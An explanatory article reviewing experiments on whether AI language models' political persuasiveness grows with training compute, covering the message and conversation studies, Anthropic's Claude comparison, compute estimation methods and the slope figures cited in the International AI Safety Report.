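# Does the persuasiveness of AI systems increase with training compute?

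## How persuasion and training compute are measured

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, hold a conversation and argue a case. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have run many experiments on whether these models can change people's minds about a policy, a product or a conspiracy theory. In many of these experiments, people's stated opinions changed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work and identifies five factors that affect how much opinions change: whether people read one message or have a dialogue, whether they know that an AI is the author, the wording of the model's instructions, whether the model has personal information about its audience, and the scale of the model.

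Developers keep training models with more computing power, which has improved the models fairly predictably on many tasks. If persuasion follows the same pattern, one can forecast a future model's persuasiveness from the size of its training run, and whoever can pay for the largest models gains an advantage in shaping opinion. Most of the evidence comes from two large projects by overlapping teams. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on short written messages with nearly 26,000 US adults ("the message study" from here on). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, reports experiments on live conversations with a model, in which about 77,000 UK adults took part ("the conversation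 study").

### The experiment

Both projects randomly assign participants to treatment and control groups, as in a drug trial. In the message study, software first assigned each participant one of ten policy proposals, such as abolishing the electoral college. It then randomly assigned 75% of participants to read a message from a language model, 5% to read one by a human author, and 20%, the control group, to read nothing. For each participant in the language model group, it also randomly chose one of 24 models and one of the three messages of about 200 words that the model had written on that issue. All participants then answered four questions about how far they agreed with the proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100.

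Assigning people to groups at random makes the comparison fair. People who would choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot probably differ from those who would not, both in their politics and in how open they are to argument. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly across the groups, apart from chance. If the groups' average opinions then differ by more than chance can explain, the message must have caused the difference.

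The persuasive effect is the average agreement among people exposed to a persuasive AI minus the average agreement in the control group, in percentage points. An effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move. It is therefore not the percentage of people who switched sides.

In the conversation study, participants rated their agreement before and after talking with the model. A control group is still needed because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, even if no one has argued with them in between, and only a control group shows how much. The first rating has another use, which an example with eight invented people illustrates.

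| Group | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20, 40, 60, 80 (mean 50) | 22, 41, 59, 82 (mean 51) |
| Talked with the AI | 30, 50, 60, 80 (mean 55) | 40, 59, 70, 87 (mean 64) |

After the conversations, the difference between the two groups' means is 64 − 51 = 13 points. Five of those points were there beforehand, because random assignment happened to put people with slightly more favourable attitudes in the AI group. A regression that adjusts for prior attitude estimates how closely people's later answers track their earlier ones (here almost one for one) and removes the initial difference, leaving an effect of about 8 points.

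With thousands of participants, head starts of this size become rare, but adjusting for earlier answers still makes the estimate more precise. Answers to political questions vary widely from person to person, and most of that variation has nothing to do with the experiment. Suppose that answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and that each group has 500 people. The 95% margin of error on the difference in means is then about ±3.1 points. If earlier answers correlate with later ones at 0.9, the adjustment shrinks the margin to about ±1.4 points, which would otherwise take more than five times as many people. This matters because two models may differ by only a point or two. In the message study, Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask for opinions on the issue beforehand. They adjusted instead for party, ideology and political knowledge, which normally predict a person's answer less closely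 than the same person's earlier answer would.

Participants who drop out after random assignment can bias the comparison between conditions. In the message study, 0.52% of participants dropped out after assignment. In the conversation study, the rate was between 1.7% and 3.5% depending on the part of the study, with some evidence that it differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the conversation analyses assuming that every dropout had kept their original opinion, and the main results held. Both projects measured opinion immediately after exposure. One month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained, so the headline figures describe the effect at its strongest.

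### Counting the computation

A model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

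For the usual kind of language model a simple approximation works well:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Estimation*, a guide to how the research organisation Epoch AI fills its public database of AI models, explains why training compute is estimated at about six operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If the developer runs the same text through the model twice, its tokens count twice. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, so only that fraction is counted.

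Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen1.5-0.5B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Llama3-8B therefore took 100 times as much compute, with 16 times the parameters and 6.25 times the tokens. The table lists these and some other open models from the conversation study. Its last column gives the base-10 logarithm of training compute, which is used below.

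| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 21.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 billion | 2.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²² | 22.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 billion | 4 trillion | 3.4 × 10²³ | 23.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 23.9 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 billion | 4 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 23.9 |
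| Llama3-405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 25.6 |

Parameter count and training compute can rank models differently. Llama3-8B has fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B but took twice as much compute to train. It took nearly as much as Qwen1.5-32B, which has four times as many parameters as Llama3-8B. This matters when comparing the two projects because the message study measured scale by parameters and the conversation study measured it by compute. Ten times the parameters means ten times the compute if the amount of training text stays the same, but a hundred times the compute if the text also grows tenfold, so no single factor converts a slope in parameters into a slope in compute.

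Many writers use "effective compute" to count improvements in training methods as extra compute, because better methods let a newer model reach the same ability with fewer operations. A method that halves the operations needed, for example, doubles the effective compute. Hackenburg and colleagues also label their scale "effective compute", but it doesn't count better algorithms. Their figures for open models come from the plain formula, except for Qwen1.5-110B-chat, which they list at 1.98 × 10²⁴ where the formula gives 2.64 × 10²⁴. That difference is too small to matter much across such a wide range of compute.

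The formula also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 300-token reply from Llama3-8B takes around 5 × 10¹² FLOP, roughly one 150-billionth of the compute used to train it. For a long time, this computation mattered little in judging a model's ability. It matters more for "reasoning" models, which write out long reasoning before they reply and perform better as a result. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, from its test scores, on the grounds that computation at answering time had raised them.

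Companies such as OpenAI and xAI do not publish parameter or token counts for their main models, so outsiders estimate training compute from test scores or from hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed the developer achieved in practice, typically 30% to 50%. For ImageGPT, an early image model from OpenAI, Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 chip-days by a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, assumed 30% use, and arrived at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Estimates are less precise when the inputs are not public. Epoch AI estimated that the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for between 90 and 165 days, and the high ends of those ranges together imply more than four times as much compute as the low ends.

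A closed model's training compute can also be estimated from its scores on standard tests, using the relationship between scores and compute in models whose compute is known. The GPT-4o estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP was made this way. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also makes a closed model's estimated compute depend partly on how well the model performs, and Epoch AI advises against using such estimates to study how test scores depend on compute. This objection applies less to persuasion, which is not one of those tests, but a more capable model will still tend to get a higher estimate, however much compute its developer used. A later version number doesn't reliably indicate a large increase in compute either. OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation as for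 the one before, until GPT-5, which Epoch AI treats as an exception.

### After pretraining

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. In post-training, developers make the model usable by fine-tuning it on examples of good conversations and adjusting it according to human ratings of its replies. They may also train it for particular skills. The approximation above covers only pretraining, and Epoch AI's database lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

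The largest models usually get the most post-training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scale. To address this, the researchers took open models in their raw pretrained state and, within each study, post-trained them all in the same way. The message study used 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, and the conversation study used 100,000 ordinary conversations. Neither dataset was designed to teach persuasion. Differences among these "chat-tuned" models within each study therefore cannot come from differences in post-training. The researchers could not do this with closed models such as GPT-4o, so they used these "developer post-trained" models as released, with whatever undisclosed training the company had given them.

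Two models can therefore be at the same point on the compute scale and still be quite different. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers helped run the conversation study, gives the example of two versions of the same leading model, released seven months apart, that were equal in scale but had different post-training.

### The logarithmic scale

The models in the conversation study run from 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, a ratio of more than 60,000. On an ordinary axis nearly all of them would pile up at the left edge. A logarithmic axis gives every multiplication by ten the same width, so the step from 10²² to 10²³ is as wide as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A straight line on such an axis has the form

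effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the slope per tenfold increase. Suppose that b is 2 points and that a model trained with 10²² FLOP moves opinion by 5 points. Then the line gives 7 points at 10²³ and 9 points at 10²⁴. Doubling the compute adds 0.3 × b, or 0.6 of a point.

Each further point of persuasion takes several times as much compute as the last. Going from 5 points to 7 takes an extra 9 × 10²² FLOP, and going from 7 to 9 takes an extra 9 × 10²³. Plotted against raw compute, the same line becomes a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted their message results on both raw and logarithmic axes, and "diminishing returns" in their paper's title refers primarily to this growing compute requirement. The title is compatible with the later finding that persuasion rises with scale, because a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits both descriptions.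 The findings would disagree about the shape only if the line also bent on the logarithmic axis.

The slopes in the two papers are not directly comparable. The message study used natural logarithms, so its slope gives the change in persuasiveness each time the number of parameters is multiplied by about 2.72. Multiplying that slope by 2.3 converts it to the change per tenfold increase, but the increase is still in parameters rather than training compute.

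### From people to models

The slope comes from a two-stage meta-regression. First, the researchers estimate each model's persuasive effect, and the standard error of that estimate, by comparing people exposed to the model with the control group. Then they fit a line relating those effects to the logarithm of compute, giving more weight to more precise estimates. In the simplest version, an estimate with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. In the conversation study, the regression also gave each of the three component studies its own intercept, so that a study with unusually persuadable participants would not distort the slope. In the message study, the first stage estimated an effect for each of the 720 AI-written messages, and the second stage accounted for each message's model and issue.

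Although tens of thousands of people took part in these experiments, the precision of the slope is limited by the number of models. Everyone who talked with Llama3-8B contributes to the same point on the graph, because they all talked with a model of the same compute. Hackenburg and colleagues count 17 distinct base models in their analysis of scale, listed as 22 entries because some appear in more than one study. The message study had 24 models. Similarly, if a researcher used data on twenty schools to find out whether larger schools teach better, testing another thousand pupils at each would make the averages more exact but would not add any schools to the comparison. Each model also has quirks from its training text or design, and these do not average out as more people talk with it. Treating every participant as separate evidence about compute would therefore make the slope's margin of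 error far too small.

Randomly assigning participants to models gives a reliable estimate of each model's effect. But developers chose how much compute to use for each model, and those who used the most also tended to have newer methods, better data and more elaborate post-training. Random assignment of participants doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effects of these other differences.

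## The view that persuasion rises with every tenfold increase in compute

On this view, multiplying a model's training compute by ten raises its persuasiveness by about the same number of points, regardless of how much compute it started with. The best evidence comes from the conversation study, which covered enough models, over a wide enough range of compute, to estimate the increase. An earlier, smaller experiment at Anthropic suggested a similar trend.

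### Generations of Claude

In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its researchers picked 28 topics on which few people hold settled opinions, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and prepared a claim on each side of every topic, 56 in all. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated their support again. A model's score was the average change in rating. Each model wrote arguments under four different prompts, and three people rated each argument, for about 670 ratings per model. Some of the 3,832 participants wrote arguments themselves, to provide a human benchmark.

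The experiment compared five models in two classes. The compact class, of smaller, faster and cheaper models, contained Claude Instant 1.2 and the newer Claude 3 Haiku. The frontier class contained Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus. In both classes, each generation was more persuasive than the one before. Claude 3 Opus's arguments did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from those written by humans. Anthropic concluded that models become more persuasive as they get "larger and more capable".

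The company gave no parameter counts or training compute for these models, so "larger" was an inference. Generation is an imperfect proxy for compute, because newer models also tend to differ in training text, methods and post-training. Even if compute explained all of the difference in persuasiveness, nobody could calculate a slope without knowing whether compute had grown threefold or thirtyfold between generations. With only five models, chance would also put both the two compact models and the three frontier models in the expected order about one time in twelve, even if generation made no difference.

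The control condition also had a weakness, though a less serious one. Its participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their answers. But people probably give steadier answers about such facts than about the ethics of space exploration, so this control could miss some of the drift that comes from asking about an unfamiliar topic twice. Such drift would inflate every model's score by a similar amount, so it would affect the comparison of persuasion with no persuasion more than the comparison between model generations.

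### Seventeen models in conversation

The conversation study compared models by a measured or estimated compute figure for each one, rather than by generation. Hackenburg and colleagues released it as a preprint in July 2025, and the main slopes are the same in the version that *Science* accepted. The work consists of three studies of UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The table shows how much each study contributed to the analysis of scale. Its last two columns exclude model versions that the researchers had trained specifically to persuade.

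| Study | Dates | Participants | Issues in the scale analysis | Models in the scale analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 29,560 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | March to April 2025 | 27,605 | 697 | 5 |
| 3 | April to May 2025 | 19,812 | 697 | 4 |

The total of 76,977 participants counts each person once for every study they joined. Based on Prolific's account numbers, 42,357 different people took part.

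The ratings before and after the conversation each came from three questions about a political issue. During the conversation, the model was instructed to persuade the participant to take a particular side. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, or continue for up to 10. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

For the first study, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten issues from YouGov opinion polls. They chose issues on which public support was moderate, because an argument can't raise agreement much if nearly everyone already agrees. They also balanced left-leaning and right-leaning positions. The later studies covered a much broader list of issues, from mortgage rates to national security.

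In every conversation, the model received instructions to use one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. One was to tell stories, another was to present many facts, and another was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each model's measured effect is therefore an average over the eight strategies, which makes it less likely that a rise with scale comes from a single set of instructions that only large models can follow.

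Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasion may rise faster with scale in conversation than in single messages. GPT-4o's 200-word messages moved opinion by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 points and a further 3.6. The suggestion seems plausible, because a model in conversation has to answer objections it could not have prepared for, which gives a more capable model more opportunities to do better. The study does not test this directly, since small models took part only in conversations.

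The 17 models run from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Grok-3, a more than 10,000-fold range in training compute. Ten are open models that the researchers chat-tuned on the same 100,000 conversations. The other seven were post-trained by their developers: two of Alibaba's own chat versions of Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, two releases of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

### The three steps of the analysis

In the first step, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each model's effect against the control group, separately within each study. They left out the versions trained to persuade, so this step used about 51,500 of the 76,977 responses. It produced 22 estimates, one for each model in each study.

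In the second step they pooled the 22 estimates in a meta-regression, which can be written as

effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10²¹) + study term + remainder

Dividing by 10²¹ only keeps the numbers small. The term a is then the effect the line predicts in the first study for a model trained on 10²¹ FLOP, and b is still the slope per tenfold increase. The remainder is what the line doesn't explain, including chance differences between groups of participants and anything peculiar to a model, such as unusually good training text.

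The study term (a study fixed effect) is zero for the first study and has a separate value for each of the other two, so each study has its own intercept. This matters because the largest models appeared mainly in the later studies, which also used different issues. With the term included, only differences between models in the same study affect the slope.

The studies turned out to be very similar. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o was tested in all three, and its effect was 8.4 points in the first, 8.5 in the second and 8.6 in the third. In the regression on all models, the study term was −0.1 for the second study and +0.9 for the third, and neither is clearly different from zero.

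The meta-regression is Bayesian: it starts with a range of values the slope might have and uses the data to estimate how probable each one is. Its results are an average and a 95% credible interval, which contains the slope with 95% probability, given the data, the statistical model and the starting assumptions. Hackenburg and colleagues also call their regression "robust", which usually means that one or two AI models far from the line can't move it much.

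The third step is to check whether a straight line is good enough. The researchers fitted a second regression that allowed a curve, compared how well the two would predict models left out of the fitting, and kept the straight line because the curve was not significantly better.

### The slopes

For all models together, the slope is +1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% credible interval from 1.07 to 2.13. For the chat-tuned models alone it is +1.83, with an interval from 1.42 to 2.25. Both intervals lie well above zero. In the first study, where the study term is zero, the two lines are:

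| Models | Fitted line | 95% credible interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| All | effect = 1.39 + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10²¹) | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Chat-tuned | effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10²¹) | 1.42 to 2.25 |

Llama3-70B, for example, took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is 6,300 times 10²¹, and the base-10 logarithm of 6,300 is 3.80. The chat-tuned line gives 0.43 + 1.83 × 3.80 = 7.4 points, and the measured effect was 7.95. The next table repeats this calculation for every chat-tuned model. For models in the second study, the calculation also subtracts the study term of 0.45.

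| Model | Study | Training compute (FLOP) | Measured effect | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1 | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1 | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.68 | 3.02 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 5.8 × 10²² | 3.07 | 3.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.44 | 4.50 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 1 | 3.4 × 10²³ | 4.89 | 5.05 |
| Llama3-8B | 1 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.24 | 5.66 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 1 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.35 | 5.71 |
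| Qwen1.5-72B | 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.26 | 6.13 |
| Llama3-70B | 1 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.95 | 7.38 |
| Llama3-405B | 1 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.70 | 8.78 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2 | 7.5 × 10²³ | 5.92 | 5.24 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 2 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.10 | 8.36 |

The smallest model had little effect on opinion, and the largest moved it about seven times as far. Between them, larger models weren't always more persuasive. Qwen1.5-14B was slightly less persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and Qwen1.5-72B was less persuasive than Qwen1.5-32B. Most of these effects have standard errors of 0.5 to 0.6 points, so reversals of this size are unsurprising even if persuasion rises steadily. On average, the measured effects lie about 0.6 points from the line, which is small compared with the 7.5-point difference between the smallest and largest models.

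The slope is precise because the chat-tuned models span 3.7 orders of magnitude of compute. Over a range that wide, an error of half a point at either end changes the slope only a little. If every model had fallen within a single order of magnitude, the same errors in the individual effects would have made the interval nearly four times as wide, and a slope of 1.83 would have been hard to distinguish from one close to zero.

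The main evidence for this view comes from the chat-tuned models. Anthropic could not rule out that its newer models were more persuasive because of better post-training. These ten models all had the same post-training, and persuasion still rose with compute. It also rose within each family of models, so the slope does not depend on comparing Meta's models with Alibaba's. Llama3-405B took about 50 times as much compute to train as Llama3-8B. Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so the extra compute came entirely from the larger number of parameters. The larger model was more persuasive by 3.5 points in the first study and by 2.2 points in the second, which repeated the comparison with different issues and Llama 3.1. On the trend line for the chat-tuned models, an increase in compute of this size corresponds to 3.1 points.

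This second comparison also addresses a weakness in the first study, where ten of the twelve chat-tuned estimates rest on just ten issues. Persuasiveness might have risen with scale because of something particular to those issues, such as large models happening to know more about them. The larger Llama was still clearly more persuasive across 697 issues.

Compute and generic chat-tuning were also enough to match a leading commercial product. Llama3-405B, which had no post-training beyond the 100,000 ordinary conversations, moved opinion by 8.7 points. GPT-4o, which had similar estimated training compute and all of OpenAI's post-training, moved it by 8.4 points in the same study.

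### Which slope was planned in advance

Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all three studies, meaning they publicly filed their plans before collecting the data. Preregistration stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one with the most interesting result. The plan applied the three steps to all models together, so the slope of 1.59 is the preregistered result. The separate regressions for chat-tuned and for developer post-trained models were not in the plan.

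The planned slope therefore mixes models with different post-training, and the slope that holds post-training constant came from an unplanned analysis. This is a limited concern, because giving ten models identical post-training is a lot of work and is done to compare them with each other, so the idea for the comparison is unlikely to have come only after seeing the results. The two slopes are also close. Each lies inside the other's credible interval, and the preregistered slope alone still supports the conclusion that persuasion rises with compute.

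Two further checks barely change the results. Assuming that nobody who dropped out was persuaded lowers the slope for all models from 1.59 to 1.58 and leaves the slope for chat-tuned models at 1.83. People who answer surveys on Prolific also differ from the general public, so Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with the sample weighted to match the 2021 UK census in age, sex and education, and the results were substantively the same. Weighting can't correct for other differences, such as an unusual willingness to discuss politics with a chatbot, but these could produce a slope only if they made people respond more to large models than to small ones.

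### How much a tenfold increase adds

With the chat-tuned slope, doubling a model's training compute adds about 0.55 of a point, and one extra point takes about 3.5 times as much compute. With the slope for all models, one extra point takes about 4.3 times as much, with a credible interval from about 3 times to nearly 9 times. Whether persuasion rises is therefore much clearer from the data than how much compute a given gain would take.

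Hackenburg and colleagues use the slope for all models to project how persuasive future models could be. They estimate that current frontier models (the most capable as of May 2025) have an average persuasive effect of 10.6 points. Ten times as much compute would add 1.59 points (a 15% increase), and a hundred times as much would add 3.19 points (30%). These gains are modest for any one conversation, but a system that talks with millions of people would have them in every conversation.

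These projections extend the line beyond the largest models in the study, from the end where the evidence is weakest. The chat-tuned models stop at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The only models above that are GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, whose compute is known only from outside estimates and whose post-training is unknown. Among all developer post-trained models, the slope was just +0.32 and not reliably different from zero. The slope of 1.83 is well supported from about 10²² to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the projections also assume that whatever makes larger models more persuasive in this range continues to do so above it.

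Larger models may be more persuasive because they have more knowledge. Pretraining on more text, with more parameters to store what is in it, should give a model more facts to draw on when someone raises an objection. Across the conversation study as a whole, models tended to be more persuasive when they made more fact-checkable claims. Consistent with this explanation, larger chat-tuned models made a reliably higher proportion of accurate claims, so their advantage in persuasion does not seem to have come from making more things up. The explanation is still after the fact, because the study did not vary models' knowledge while holding compute constant.

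### The figure in the *International AI Safety Report*

The slope has since reached policymakers through the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the second edition of a review of the science on AI risks. Governments initiated the review at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition. In their chapter on influence and manipulation, Bengio and colleagues state that persuasiveness increases with model scale and include a chart of the 17 models from the conversation study. Later, discussing how AI systems might become more manipulative, they write that each tenfold increase in training compute raises persuasiveness by "around 1.8 percentage points".

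The 1.8 figure is the slope for chat-tuned models, rounded from 1.83. The preregistered slope for all 17 models would round to 1.6. The 1.8 figure is the right one to quote for the effect of compute when post-training stays the same. But Bengio and colleagues do not mention that it comes from the chat-tuned models only, and their chart shows all 17. Someone who used 1.8 to forecast the persuasiveness of the models that companies release would expect a hundredfold increase in compute to add 3.6 points, compared with 3.2 using the slope for all models. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either slope.

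The chart's caption could also mislead because it says that people who interacted with models trained on more compute were more likely to change their beliefs. The experiment measured the average shift in agreement, not how many people changed their beliefs.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the number to a single study and note that there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside experiments. Even with a more persuasive model, getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and people who hear several competing views may be less affected by any one of them.

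The *International AI Safety Report* relies on the same data as the conversation study, so it doesn't provide a second measurement of the slope. The people involved also overlap. Kobi Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt, who worked on the conversation study, were informal reviewers of the report, their co-author Helen Margetts was a senior adviser, and AISI staff helped run its secretariat. The figures of 1.59 and 1.8 in the two publications come from two analyses of one set of experiments.

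## The view that gains level off once a model can do the task

The message study also found that larger models were more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that much larger successors to the leading models of spring 2024 would be only slightly more persuasive in 200-word messages. They reasoned that small models often failed to write a usable argument, while the leading models already wrote one every time and so may have little left to improve in a message of that length.

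### The models and their messages

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the experiment on Prolific over five weeks in April and May 2024, with 25,982 US adults. They tested two leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and 22 open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The open models came from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon). A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, mostly with similar designs and training text, so comparing models within a family comes close to isolating the effect of size.

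To choose the 10,000 tuning examples that all the open models would share, the researchers ran a pilot with 2,325 people. They tuned one mid-sized model, Llama-2-7B, on three different public datasets and compared the results with Meta's own tuned version. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, so the choice of dataset probably had little influence on the main results, although the pilot tested only one size of model.

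Each model wrote 30 messages, three on each of ten issues, with each of the three in response to a slightly different prompt. The issues included Medicaid work requirements, assisted suicide for the terminally ill, and tighter border restrictions. All ten came from an earlier experiment, which had shown that short messages could shift opinion on them and that neither Democrats nor Republicans were close to unanimous. Ten human-written messages from the same experiment served as a benchmark.

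Readers were not spread evenly over the models. The software divided them equally among four size classes, and the classes held very different numbers of models:

| Size class | Models | Readers per model (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 | 350 |
| 9 to 40 billion | 6 | 810 |
| About 70 billion | 2 | 2,440 |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 2,440 |

This design gives the most precise estimates for the largest models, which helps in judging whether persuasion levels off, but its estimate for each small model is noisy.

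### The multilevel model

The 720 estimated effects, one per message, are not independent pieces of evidence about size. Messages by the same model share its strengths and weaknesses, and messages on the same issue share an audience that may be easy or hard to move. Hackenburg and colleagues handled this with a multilevel model, which in words is

effect = a + b × size + issue term + (issue slope × size) + model term + message term + sampling error

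Size is the natural logarithm of the parameter count, minus a constant chosen so that *a* is the effect of a model of average size. The slope *b* is the average gain per unit of size. The issue term is how persuadable people are on an issue, and the issue slope lets the effect of size vary by issue. The model term is the amount by which all of a model's messages are more or less persuasive than its size would predict. The message term is the corresponding amount for a single message.

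The regression assumes that the model terms follow a bell curve around zero and estimates the curve's width. It handles the message and issue terms the same way. If a small model writes one unusually persuasive message, the regression therefore attributes the result mostly to chance variation between messages, and the message adds very little evidence that small models persuade well.

The sampling errors need separate treatment, because all 72 AI-written messages on an issue share one control group of about 520 people. If the control group for the electoral college happens to favour abolition by a point more than the population does, every message on that issue will look a point weaker than it is. Treating the 72 errors as independent would make this shared chance error look like a real difference between issues.

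To prevent this, the researchers gave the regression a covariance matrix, a table of how large each estimate's error is likely to be and how it varies with the errors of the other estimates. The matrix has ten blocks, one per issue. The off-diagonal entries within each block account for the error that messages share through their control group. Entries outside the blocks are zero because different people answered about different issues. The correction matters more for the average effect than for the slope, since an error that lowers every model's estimate on an issue equally doesn't change the slope.

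### What the regression found

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a model of average size (points) | 5.77 | 4.07 to 7.48 |
| Slope per natural-log unit of parameters (points) | 1.26 | 0.65 to 1.87 |
| Standard deviation between messages | 3.42 | 2.86 to 3.98 |
| Standard deviation between models | 0.98 | 0.11 to 1.77 |
| Standard deviation between issues | 2.32 | 1.21 to 4.41 |
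| Standard deviation of the slope between issues | 0.87 | 0.52 to 1.56 |
| Correlation between an issue's effect and its slope | 0.35 | −0.43 to 0.86 |

A single message moved opinion by 5.77 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues give this as the effect of a model with 37.9 billion parameters, which seems to be the plain average of the 24 model sizes. The two closed models raise that average a lot, and 14 of the 24 models have 7 billion parameters or fewer. If the regression constant is the estimated effect at the average of the logarithms of model size, as is usual, then 5.77 points is the effect of a considerably smaller model, though the slope is the same either way.

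The slope of 1.26 means that doubling a model's parameters adds about 0.9 points and multiplying them by ten adds about 2.9. The interval is well above zero, so the message study, like the conversation study, found that larger models are more persuasive.

Two models of the same size typically differ in persuasiveness by about as much as a doubling of size would explain. Messages vary far more. After the regression accounts for the model and the issue, a difference of one standard deviation between messages equals the effect of a fifteenfold difference in parameters. Someone choosing a message for a campaign would therefore often gain more by having one model write several and testing them than by switching to a much larger model.

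The gain from model size also differs by issue. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, the preprint of the message study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) plot a separate line for each issue. Messages on affirmative action had little effect, and larger models added little to it. Both the effect and the gain from size were much larger on privatizing veterans' healthcare. Returns to size may diminish faster on some issues, or size may raise persuasion by a similar proportion on every issue, which gives fewer points where people are hard to persuade. Either way, a forecast for a new issue is less certain than the average slope suggests.

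### Checks on the slope

Model families differ in more than size, and if the better families also tended to have larger models, the slope would partly reflect that. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a separate intercept for each family, so that Qwen models, for example, were compared only with other Qwen models. The association between size and persuasiveness remained.

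The sizes of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are unpublished, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. They regarded this as a conservative lower bound, since unconfirmed reports put GPT-4 at about 1.7 trillion. The results stayed similar when they assumed larger sizes, up to and beyond a trillion. If the two models are larger than 300 billion parameters, the same persuasiveness took more parameters, and returns diminish faster than the main analysis implies.

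Pythia-70M, the smallest model, wrote particularly poor text. Readers were much more likely to recognize its messages as AI-written, and 2.17% of its readers (only eight people) dropped out, compared with 0.52% overall. Excluding this model did not change the conclusion. The amount of training text, used as an alternative measure of scale, predicted persuasiveness far less well than the number of parameters did.

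Direct comparisons between models also support the view that gains level off. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which probably has less than a fortieth of their parameters. Llama-2-13B also did about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

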